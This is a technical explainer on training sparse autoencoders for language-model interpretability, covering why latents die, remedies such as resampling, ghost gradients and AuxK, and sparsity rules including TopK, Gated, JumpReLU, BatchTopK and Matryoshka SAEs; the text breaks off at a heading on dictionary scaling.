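**A pre-encoder bias.** Bricken and colleagues subtracted the vector b before encoding because, on artificial data with a constant offset, SAEs without this step failed to show an expected pattern. The subtraction doesn't let the SAE compute anything new, since

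E(x − b) + a = Ex + (a − Eb)

and a suitable choice of the encoder biases a gives the same result. Any benefit must therefore come from making training easier. For example, they started b at the geometric median of the data, so the SAE did not have to learn it from scratch. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later recipe that reaches lower loss without the subtraction. That recipe changed many other things too, but it does show that the pre-encoder bias was not essential.

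**Untied weights.** In a tied SAE, the encoder detects each latent with the same direction that the decoder uses to represent it. This works well if the directions are at right angles, but overlapping directions cause false detections. Separate encoder weights can reduce these errors, as in the two-dimensional example earlier. In Nanda's SAE, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder weights was only 0.5, where 1 would mean they pointed the same way. Training clearly uses the extra freedom, although that alone doesn't prove the dictionary is better.

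Cunningham and colleagues preferred tied weights because they halve the memory and make clear which direction represents a feature. Tying the weights did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it did on MLP layers, where separate weights also kept more latents alive. This is more direct evidence than Anthropic published, and it suggests that the benefit of separate weights depends on where in the model the activations come from. Anthropic's 2024 recipe kept the weights separate but initialized the encoder as a copy of the decoder.

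**A lower learning rate.** The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Bricken and colleagues compared several rates and training lengths, and found that lower rates gave lower loss and more latents in the high-density cluster if training lasted long enough. Conmy's runs with a lower rate had more active latents per token and recovered no more of the loss. He had stopped them early, though, so the two results may be compatible.

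Conmy ranked the width of the dictionary as most important, followed by the resampling of dead latents. He ranked the learning rate lower and found no clear benefit from shuffling the data. His experiments were also quick and informal. The evidence for width is the strongest, because recovered loss also rises with size in Anthropic's own series of dictionaries. The evidence for large amounts of data is weaker, though there are good reasons to expect a benefit. None of these choices changed the theory of superposition or the aim of the SAE.

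### Latents that almost never fire

The ultralow density cluster was a bigger problem for Nanda. It contained about 60% of his latents, compared with only 7% in Bricken and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionary. The figures are not directly comparable, because Nanda counted every latent active on fewer than one token in 10,000, a much looser limit than one in a million, and used a simpler method of resetting latents. Still, his histogram had two distinct peaks, and removing the whole cluster lowered the recovered loss only from 92% to 91%, so most of his dictionary was contributing almost nothing.

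Nanda also found that these latents had nearly identical encoder weights but widely varying decoder directions. On one input, 95% of them were active. A second SAE with a different random start produced a cluster with almost the same encoder direction, so he suspected the direction reflected something real in the subject model. He couldn't work out what it meant. When he forced a new SAE to avoid it, another cluster formed around a different direction.

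The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* offered an explanation. Some latents never develop a useful decoder direction, so training pushes their activity down whenever they become active. The pre-encoder bias provides an extra way to suppress them. Some neurons in the subject model are only weakly active across the whole dataset, and subtracting the bias leaves each of them as a nearly constant, nonzero input to the encoder. If that input is about −0.2, a positive weight on it lowers the latent's value on every token, just as a negative bias would. Training suppresses all the failing latents through the same neurons, so their encoder weights become similar.

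Anthropic confirmed some implications of this account on larger models. If it is right, the shared direction reflects a property of the subject model, but not a concept that the model represents. The underlying problem is that the L1 penalty makes latents inactive before they learn to represent anything useful. In Anthropic's very wide dictionaries, most latents were in the cluster, so adding more latents mostly added useless ones.

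## Why do latents die during training, and what keeps them alive?

Latents in the ultralow-density cluster still fire occasionally, but others stop firing altogether. The 2024 papers count a latent as dead if it doesn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. In a straightforward implementation, a dead latent uses as much memory and computation as a live one but adds nothing to the reconstruction. The share of dead latents tends to grow as the dictionary gets larger, so they were a direct obstacle to scaling.

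### Why a silent latent stays silent

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. If the gradient is zero, the weight stays where it is. For latent i, the encoder computes a pre-activation uᵢ and passes it through the ReLU:

uᵢ = Eᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ)

Eᵢ is the latent's row of encoder weights and aᵢ is its bias. When uᵢ is negative, zᵢ is zero, and a small change to Eᵢ or aᵢ leaves it at zero. The loss doesn't change either, so both gradients are zero. The latent's dictionary direction Dᵢ also gets no gradient, because the decoder multiplies it by zᵢ. If this happens on every input, Eᵢ, aᵢ and Dᵢ never change.

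A latent can be dead even if its direction is right. The third latent in the earlier two-dimensional example did not fire on (0.6, 0.8), where its pre-activation was −1.5. If every activation along that direction were this short, the latent would never fire, and training would never lower its threshold.

Latents that do fire can be on their way to dying. Writing r for the reconstruction error x − x̂, the loss changes with zᵢ at the rate

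λ − 2Dᵢ · r

Training makes the latent more active only when this rate is negative, which requires the error r to have a component along Dᵢ greater than λ/2. A random direction rarely meets this condition. In 512 dimensions, Dᵢ · r is negative half the time, and its typical size is only about 4% of the length of r. Whenever the latent fires without reducing the error enough to offset the L1 penalty, training lowers its pre-activation. This can continue until no input activates the latent, killing it before it finds a useful direction.

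A dead latent can return only if something outside it changes. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes two ways this happens in TopK SAEs. Some latents had positive pre-activations but never ranked among the k largest, and they came back when competing latents became less active. Others had negative pre-activations on every input and came back only as the shared vector b moved. When the researchers held b fixed, this second group stayed dead for the whole run.

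### What raises the death rate

Bricken and colleagues listed several factors that seemed to affect the number of dead latents: too high a learning rate, too small a batch size, too many training steps, the choice of optimizer, and redundant data, meaning repeated passes over the same dataset or too many tokens from the same text. They gave no figures for the effect of each factor.

Most of the list fits the mechanism. With a high learning rate, a single step can push a latent's pre-activation below zero for every input. Small batches make each step noisier, especially for latents that rarely fire. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 fires in only about one in twelve batches of 8,192 tokens, the size Bricken and colleagues used, so one unusual token can determine the latent's whole update. Redundant data probably does similar harm, because many near-copies of one activation push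 the latent in the same direction.

Longer training gives latents more time to die, but the effect depends on the method. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, SAEs with remedies against dead latents had a spike in dead latents early in training, then generally fewer as training continued. They also noticed that the number could drop when they lowered the learning rate late in a run, which fits the first item on the 2023 list.

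### Resampling

The remedy of Bricken and colleagues was to give dead latents a fresh start, aimed at inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They called it resampling:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps, or about 102 million activation vectors.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random sample of 819,200 inputs.
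3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, rescale it to length 1, and make it the latent's new dictionary direction.
5. Use the same input as the latent's new encoder weights, rescaled to 0.2 times the average length of the living latents' encoder weights. Set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's stored values for every weight and bias that has changed.

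Squaring the loss concentrates the new latents on the inputs with the highest loss, since an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen. The short encoder weights make a new latent fire only weakly at first, and only on inputs like the one it came from. Bricken and colleagues considered this crucial for limiting the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. The last step is necessary because the optimizer, Adam, bases each update partly on past gradients, which belonged to the old latent.

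Resampling lowered the total loss, produced more latents in the high-density cluster, and worked better than giving the dead latents new random weights. However, the loss jumped at the resets, and resetting too often made training diverge. All four resets fell within the first tenth of a run of one million steps, so nothing revived a latent that died later.

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that wider SAEs had a larger share of dead latents, and that very large ones could easily end up with more than half their latents dead, even with resampling.

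### Ghost gradients

Anthropic proposed ghost gradients in the same update. Instead of resetting dead latents a few times, the method gives them an artificial gradient throughout training. It runs the SAE a second time using only the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU, and compares their output with the error that the living latents have left:

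g = s Σᵢ exp(uᵢ)Dᵢ, summed over the dead latents

Ghost loss = c‖r − g‖²

- g is the combined output of the dead latents.
- s is a number that makes g half as long as the error r.
- c is a number that makes the ghost loss as large as the ordinary reconstruction loss.

Training holds s and c constant when computing gradients. The exponential is always positive and rising, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation receives a gradient. Because g is only half as long as the error it should match, that gradient tends to push the pre-activations up.

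With ghost gradients, very few latents were dead, and often none were. The SAEs did at least as well as resampled ones with the same number of living latents, but ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation. If half the latents in an ordinary SAE die, an SAE half as wide with ghost gradients has as many living latents for the same computation, provided that none of its own die. If more than half die, ghost gradients take less computation for the same number of living latents.

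The case for ghost gradients weakened within weeks. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had been a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones, and Anthropic said it didn't understand well when or why they helped. In March, Anthropic reported that after other changes, including bug fixes, several of its earlier improvements no longer had a meaningful effect.

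Anthropic asked readers to treat these informal updates like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The updates show a team improving its training by trial and error, sometimes without knowing which change had helped.

### Starting latents in a better position

By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training without them. Two parts of the new training recipe relate directly to why latents die.

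The first is initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder weights start equal to its dictionary direction. A latent with unrelated random encoder weights may fire on an activation that points away from its dictionary direction, and training then suppresses it. With the transpose and zero biases, a latent fires only when the activation points at least partly along its direction. Because the SAE has reconstructed little at the start, nearly all of the activation is still error, so the latent is likely to be useful from the first step.

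The second is a gradual increase in the sparsity penalty, whose coefficient λ rises from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training steps. While λ is small, a latent can stay alive by reducing the error only slightly, which gives training some time to improve its direction before the full penalty applies.

The recipe also limited the size of each gradient, lowered the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of training, and stopped fixing the dictionary directions at length 1. Anthropic thought this last change mattered most for the loss. It had not tested every change separately, so its figures don't show which ones kept the latents alive.

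Anthropic had used the recipe with dictionaries of up to a few million latents "without issues", but warned that the starting position might cause trouble in larger ones, because the initial error grew with the number of latents. A short calculation shows why. Suppose there are m latents with random directions of length c in an n-dimensional space, and the encoder is the transpose of the decoder. About half of the latents fire on any activation x, and their combined output is roughly

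x̂ ≈ (mc²/2n)x

With n = 4,096 and c = 0.1, the output starts at about 1.3 times the activation for 1 million latents and about 41 times for 34 million. When the output overshoots this badly, the error points in the opposite direction to the activation, so training pushes down every latent that fires. Shorter starting directions would prevent this. Anthropic adjusted the length to the size of the SAE, though it says it didn't do so in a principled way.

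### The auxiliary loss

Gao and colleagues also started the encoder parallel to the decoder, an idea they presented at about the same time as Anthropic. They added an auxiliary loss called AuxK, which resembles ghost gradients but is simpler and cheaper:

e = x − x̂

ê = Σᵢ zᵢDᵢ, summed over the q dead latents with the largest activations

Loss = ‖e‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

- e is the error that the SAE leaves when it works normally.
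- ê is the dead latents' attempt to reconstruct that error.
- q is about half the number of dimensions of the activation space, for example 512.
- α is a small number, typically 1/32.

The dead latents act as a second SAE trained on the reconstruction error of the first. Once a latent has learned a direction that explains part of that error, it is more likely to be among the k largest activations and so be used in the main SAE's reconstruction. AuxK reuses pre-activations that the encoder has already computed, so it adds only about 10% to training compute. On large runs the AuxK loss was occasionally an invalid number, which the researchers replaced with zero to keep the run from failing.

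Gao and colleagues tested these remedies on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using an autoencoder with 2 million latents, 32 of which could be active at once. Without any remedy, up to 90% of the latents were dead. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to the combination of AuxK and the parallel start. In a separate experiment with about 131,000 latents, the parallel start also lowered the reconstruction error substantially. Scaling the encoder so that reconstructions began at the same length as the inputs made no difference with the parallel start and made results slightly worse without it.

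These ablations are better evidence than anything Anthropic had published on the subject, because they separate the effects of the remedies. But they don't show that AuxK is the only way to keep latents alive. Gao and colleagues also trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small, resampling them four times, and these generally had no more dead latents than the TopK SAEs.

### How many latents survived

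Templeton and colleagues used Anthropic's April recipe for Claude 3 Sonnet. It worked well for the smallest dictionary, but most of the latents in the largest one died. The GPT-4 dictionary of Gao and colleagues did much better:

| Subject model | Latents | Dead | Living, by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
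| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million |

The last figure assumes that "16 million" means 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. On that assumption, the GPT-4 dictionary had half as many latents as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary but a third more living latents. Within Anthropic's series, making the dictionary eight times wider, from 4 million to 34 million latents, multiplied the living latents by only 4.3. If 93% of the latents in the largest dictionary had survived, about 31 million would have been alive. At this scale, a training change that keeps latents alive could matter as much as a large increase in compute.

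The comparison doesn't prove that AuxK made the difference, because the subject models, layers and sparsity rules also differed. The 90% and 7% figures aren't directly comparable either, because the first comes from GPT-2 small and the second from GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues did not identify why latents died in their larger dictionaries, though they expected that better training could reduce the deaths. The overshoot at the start of training is one possible cause, but they published no test of it.

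A latent can also count as dead because its feature is rare. If a latent responds correctly to a feature that appears in one token in 10 million, and tokens are independent, it has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. For a feature that appears in one token in 100 million, the chance is 90%. Some of the latents in the table's "dead" column may therefore work, but nobody can tell how many from the percentages alone.

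### Causes that later research found

Simon and colleagues showed that many latents are dead before the first training step, whereas the remedies of 2023 and 2024 mainly addressed death during training. The team trained SAEs with the same settings on different subject models and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structure.

The difference lies in the average activation μ. With the biases at zero, a latent's first pre-activation has two parts:

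uᵢ = Eᵢ · μ + Eᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part is the same for every input, and the second varies. If μ is large compared with the variation, the first part decides the latent's fate. A latent whose encoder weights point away from μ never fires, and one whose weights point towards it fires on almost everything. Simon and colleagues measured the imbalance as γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations, and derived the share of latents whose pre-activations are always negative at the start:

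Share dead ≈ Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. The formula gives almost no dead latents for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and the share approaches 50% as γ grows. TopK leaves more latents dead because it always selects the ones that point most strongly towards μ. Across 454 combinations of models and layers, the rank correlation between γ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for the ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

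Training corrects the offset slowly because b has to learn the average. On artificial data with γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps. AuxK helped when γ was moderate but not when it was high, because it gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations. Starting b at the centre of the data fixes the problem. For AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. Bricken and colleagues had already done this in 2023, for other reasons, and Gao and colleagues did it too, but Anthropic's April recipe left it out.

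The cause that Simon and colleagues found probably does not explain the dead latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. They could train SAEs without dead latents for every language model they tried, though they did not try Claude 3 Sonnet. The cause matters more for protein and vision models.

Latents can also die because activations occupy only part of the space available to them. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs effectively use only about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Latents that start in random directions point partly into the unused dimensions, where there is nothing to reconstruct. Wang and colleagues therefore confined the starting directions to the subspace in which the activations vary most. They also switched to SparseAdam, a version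 of Adam that updates a latent only when the current batch gives it a gradient. Together, these changes reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with 1 million latents on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were trained on the residual stream, where this cause should be weaker.

Recipes also began to prevent latents from dying from the start of training. In January 2025, Anthropic described one in which the starting biases make each latent fire on a fraction 10,000/m of the tokens, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents are therefore active on each token at first, compared with a few hundred in the finished Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. The sparsity penalty rises throughout the run instead of only during the first 5%. A small extra penalty applies whenever a latent is silent, so silent latents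 still receive a gradient. The recipe also multiplies the starting encoder weights by n/m, which prevents the overshoot in wide dictionaries. Anthropic called the extra penalty extremely helpful against dead latents, but again had not tested most of its choices separately.

Other researchers continued to use the auxiliary loss, with mixed results. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports that dead latents took much longer to revive in SAEs with fewer active latents, and that some of the sparsest SAEs never revived all of them.

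### Is a living latent a useful one?

A dictionary can have few dead latents and still be poor. In a comment on the paper by Bricken and colleagues, Nanda said his replication had no dead latents, despite its large ultralow-density cluster. Bricken and colleagues described the latents in such clusters as "de facto dead". With longer training, more of them died completely, which raised the count of dead latents without making the dictionary less useful. The 2023 method also tended, according to Anthropic, to produce many nearly identical latents in wide dictionaries, and these duplicates count as alive under any test.

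Simon and colleagues measured both survival and usefulness in SAEs trained on ESM3, a protein language model. For usefulness, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had a latent that detected them accurately. Starting b at the centre of the data kept nearly all latents alive, and a dictionary of 2,048 latents then captured 100 concepts. Without centring, a dictionary of that size captured 61, and one four times as large captured 73. In this case, keeping latents alive helped more than quadrupling the width. But when they rescaled the activations differently, dead latents fell from about 75% to 20% and the SAE captured fewer concepts.

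## What did new sparsity rules such as TopK add?

The L1 penalty causes some latents to stop activating during training and distorts the activations of the rest. The penalty rises as a latent's activation increases, so an SAE can lower its loss by recording each feature as slightly weaker than it is. Researchers call this shrinkage. In 2024 they tried several sparsity rules that avoid it, including the TopK rule used for the GPT-4 dictionary.

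### How the L1 penalty shrinks activations

Suppose an activation vector lies exactly along one dictionary direction of length 1, in amount t, and only that latent is active. If the SAE records the amount as z, its loss is

(t − z)² + λz

The slope of this loss is λ − 2(t − z), which reaches zero at

z = t − λ/2

With λ = 1, the SAE records a true activation of 2 as 1.5 and a true activation of 1 as 0.5, and it sets anything below 0.5 to zero. The penalty is meant to make the description sparser. Setting weak activations to zero does this, but subtracting 0.5 from strong ones doesn't, because those latents stay active.

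To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the reconstructions with the original activations:

ρ = (mean of ‖x̂‖²) / (mean of x̂ · x)

Dividing every reconstruction by ρ gives the lowest error that rescaling alone can achieve, so ρ = 1 means no shrinkage. In the example with t = 2, ρ is 2.25/3, or 0.75. For ordinary SAEs trained on a one-layer language model, ρ was below 1 and fell further as λ increased.

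Gao and colleagues used a different test. For each activation vector, they kept the set of active latents fixed and searched for the latent values that gave the lowest reconstruction error. On average, these values were larger than the original ones in ReLU SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs.

### Anthropic's tanh penalty

In February 2024, Anthropic described an attempt to remove shrinkage by changing only the penalty. Each latent contributed

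(A/B) tanh(Bz)

where A sets the strength of the penalty and B sets how quickly it levels off. Near zero, the slope is A, so a weakly active latent is under the same pressure as with an L1 penalty. For large z the slope is almost zero, and a strong activation has no reason to shrink.

The new SAEs had a better combination of L0 and recovered loss, often by a wide margin, so the penalty would have counted as a clear success by the measures researchers were using to compare SAEs. But the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced the problem to latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of tokens. Changing A and B didn't help, and the team put the penalty aside.

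The penalty itself may not have caused this problem. In August 2024, Anthropic reported that SAEs with a tanh penalty no longer had it. They had about as many high-frequency latents as other new types of SAE, and those latents were about as interpretable. The team's best guess was that the April 2024 training recipe had fixed the problem, but it had not tested which change was responsible.

### Gated SAEs

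An encoder with a ReLU would still underestimate activations even without an L1 penalty. The toy model's pentagon had the same problem. Its negative bias removed interference but also weakened real activations, and lengthening the directions corrected only the strong activations.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues therefore gave the encoder two outputs for each latent. One is a gate that decides whether the latent fires, and the other estimates how strongly:

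uᵢ = Eᵢ · (x − b) + aᵢ

vᵢ = exp(rᵢ) Eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ

zᵢ = ReLU(vᵢ) if uᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Both outputs use the same encoder direction Eᵢ. The estimate has its own scale, exp(rᵢ), and its own bias, cᵢ, so a Gated SAE needs only two extra numbers per latent. The loss has three terms:

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(uᵢ) + ‖x − x̃‖²

The L1 penalty now applies only to the gates. The third term is needed because the gate is a step function, so no gradient from the reconstruction passes back through it. Without this term, the penalty would push the gates shut, with nothing to push them open. Here x̃ is a reconstruction that uses ReLU(uᵢ) as the amounts, with a copy of the decoder that this term cannot change.

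The extra term adds up to 50% to the compute for each training step, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents. They tested both kinds of SAE on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. The Gated SAEs had the better trade-off between L0 and recovered loss at every site, and at many sites they needed only half as many active latents to recover the same loss. The Gated SAEs' value of ρ was about 1.

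Correcting shrinkage accounted for only a small part of the gain. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of an ordinary SAE and trained only a new scale and offset for each latent's amount. This removed the shrinkage but left a large gap to the Gated SAE, so most of the benefit must have come from better encoder and dictionary directions. In Gao and colleagues' refinement test, finding the best amounts for a ReLU SAE likewise closed only part of its gap to TopK.

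Some of the gap may also come from weak activations that an ordinary SAE could discard. These raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that it was sometimes better to train a ReLU SAE with a low L1 penalty and discard its weakest activations afterwards than to train one with a higher penalty.

### TopK

Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey proposed the k-sparse autoencoder in 2013, and Gao and colleagues applied it to language models in 2024. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

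z = TopK(E(x − b))

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK leaves the k largest latent pre-activations unchanged and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, pre-activations of 2, 1.1, 0.4 and 0.3 become 2, 1.1, 0 and 0. Training uses no sparsity penalty, although Gao and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents.

TopK also saves work, because k sets the L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, researchers have to train SAEs at several values of λ to find one with the L0 they want, and it is hard to compare two methods at exactly the same L0.

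With 32,768 latents, TopK had a lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and one comparable to Gated's. When Gao and colleagues held L0 at 128 and added latents, the error fell faster for TopK than for ReLU, so TopK's advantage grew with dictionary size. For a dictionary of 16 million latents, that growth matters more than how large the advantage is in a small dictionary.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream with reconstructions from SAEs with 131,072 latents, TopK also harmed the model's predictions less than the other rules did at the same L0. The same was true at equal squared error, so TopK's reconstructions apparently kept more of the information that GPT-2 uses.

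TopK has the disadvantage of using k latents on every token, however simple or complex. Gao and colleagues thought it would be better to fix only the average number of active latents per token. They also found that their SAEs overfitted to k. Allowing slightly more active latents after training lowered the error, but allowing many more raised it. Adding a second reconstruction loss with 4k active latents, at one-eighth the weight, solved the overfitting but made the results at k slightly worse.

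### JumpReLU and BatchTopK

JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold, so the number of active latents can vary. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, combined this older activation function with a penalty on L0 itself:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

In the example with a single latent, the loss is λ if the latent records t exactly and t² if it records zero. The latent should therefore fire only when t is greater than √λ, and then record t in full. With λ = 1, a true activation of 2 stays 2, and one of 0.8 becomes zero.

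Researchers had used the L1 penalty because L0 provides no useful gradient. For a single token this is still true, since a tiny change in θᵢ almost never switches a latent on or off. Averaged over many tokens, however, raising the threshold does switch off some activations just above it. Each one saves λ but makes the reconstruction worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived the slope of the average loss with respect to θᵢ:

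Slope = (R − λ)p

R measures how much the reconstruction error rises, on average, for each activation that the higher threshold removes, and p is the density of pre-activations at the threshold. Training lowers the threshold if R is greater than λ and raises it if R is smaller. The researchers estimate the slope from pre-activations in a narrow window around θᵢ. Too narrow a window makes the estimate noisy, and too wide a window makes it biased.

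A Gated SAE is a JumpReLU SAE with the threshold cᵢ − exp(rᵢ)aᵢ. The two can compute the same things after training but are trained with different losses.

In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU gave better reconstructions than Gated at the same L0. It was at least as good as TopK and often slightly better. It was also more efficient to train than either, because it needs neither the extra loss term of a Gated SAE nor the partial sort of TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called it a "mild improvement" over existing methods.

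TopK can also let the number of active latents vary between tokens if the ranking covers a whole batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the nk largest activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose k is 2 and the batch has two tokens, with pre-activations of 3, 2.5 and 2.2 on the first and 1, 0.2 and 0.1 on the second. TopK keeps the two largest on each token, while BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, which are all three on the first token and only the 1 on the second.

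A token's result should not depend on which other tokens are in its batch, so Bussmann and colleagues replaced the ranking after training with a single threshold for all latents. They set it to the smallest surviving activation in each batch, averaged over many batches. The finished SAE is therefore a JumpReLU SAE with a shared threshold. In one example, it used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

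BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. The comparison with JumpReLU was less clear. On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK did better on both reconstruction error and the effect on the model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower error but harmed predictions less only at k = 16, not at 32 or 64. Bussmann and colleagues also cited control over L0 as an advantage over JumpReLU, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already described a version of the JumpReLU penalty that lets the user set a target L0.

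### Did the latents become easier to interpret?

Lower reconstruction error at the same L0 does not guarantee better latents. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible vector, though such a dictionary would explain nothing.

When people rated latents without knowing which SAE they came from, the differences were small. In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 342 ratings on a scale from 0 (not interpretable) to 2 (interpretable). The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. In the later JumpReLU study, which used 405 ratings, people rated JumpReLU, TopK and Gated latents as similarly interpretable.

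In June 2024, Anthropic replicated the gains in reconstruction for TopK and Gated SAEs, even though it had spent less effort tuning them than its standard SAEs. A blind rating of 100 latents again showed no discernible difference. The new SAEs did have many more latents that fired often:

| SAE | L0 | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 50 | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
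| TopK, k = 20 | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 38 | 13 | 360 |

Whether these frequent latents are a problem seems to depend on L0. With k = 100, Anthropic found dozens of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. It was less concerned about SAEs with k = 20. The new rules make such a low L0 practical because they reconstruct more with each active latent. In the JumpReLU study, fewer than 0.06% of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues raised the possibility that removing them would also remove JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs.

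Automated tests were more favourable to the new rules. Gao and colleagues described latents in GPT-2 small with short patterns of tokens. The patterns for TopK latents predicted over 1.5 times as much of the latents' activity as those for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false predictions. In August, Anthropic used Claude 3 Haiku to test SAEs with about 260,000 latents. Haiku had to pick which of two latents would be active on a new piece of text in one test, and which of two nearly identical prompts would activate a given latent in another. At the same reconstruction error, the new types of SAE did better than the standard one, but the tests could hardly distinguish the new types from one another.

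These results are stronger evidence for replacing the L1 penalty than for any particular replacement. They also don't show that large dictionaries depended on the change. Templeton and colleagues still used ReLU and the L1 penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, although they thought a different objective might well be better.

### Where reconstruction and usefulness part

The disagreement between measures became clearer in 2025, when Karvonen, Rager and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven types on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M for *SAEBench* and compared them on eight measures. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had the best reconstructions with fewer than 100 active latents, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and Gated, with ReLU last. Most of these differences were much smaller between 100 and 500 active latents.

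The ranking was different on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed worse than all four leading types but were best on five of the eight measures at typical values of L0. Even ReLU SAEs came first on one test, which checks whether a single latent can identify a known concept, but only when more than 200 latents were active.

 *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this kind of SAE, which takes its name from nested Russian dolls and contains a series of nested dictionaries. With sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₛ, the first m₁ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

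x̂⁽ʲ⁾ = b + Σᵢ zᵢDᵢ, summed over the first mⱼ latents

Loss = Σⱼ ‖x − x̂⁽ʲ⁾‖²

The sizes of the nested dictionaries can be fixed before training or drawn at random for each batch. Matryoshka training changes the training objective but not how the SAE selects latents, so it needs a separate sparsity rule. Karvonen and colleagues combined it with BatchTopK. The earliest latents must reconstruct the input without the later ones, so they tend to represent general concepts, while later latents represent details. This reduces feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one that should also be active.

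One of the tests in *SAEBench* starts with a classifier that should recognise people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. Karvonen and colleagues switch off a small number of gender-related latents, usually 20, and measure how much better the classifier becomes at recognising professions. Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test and generally improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while most other types got worse. The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, possibly because such a small model represents these concepts less well. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the nested structure doesn't guarantee separate training runs will find the same useful latents.

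### The rules in use in 2025 and 2026

No single rule has replaced the others. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe combines JumpReLU with the tanh penalty that the team had put aside a year earlier. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty, while *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) uses TopK, citing evidence that it is easier to train and reconstructs better. BatchTopK is also used outside language models. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applies it to a model that designs molecules, together with a form of the resampling that Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs, with a fixed threshold after training.

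*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the single-step encoder that all these rules share. Its SAE uses matching pursuit, a classic method that picks the dictionary direction that best fits the input, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what is left.

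## How does a dictionary improve with more compute?

A wider SAE takes more compute to train, whatever its sparsity rule. In 2023 nobody knew how much a dictionary would improve with more compute, or how to divide that compute between more latents and more data. Anthropic and OpenAI both trained series of SAEs and fitted scaling laws to the results. These formulas predict loss from compute, data or the number of latents.

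### The price of a wider dictionary

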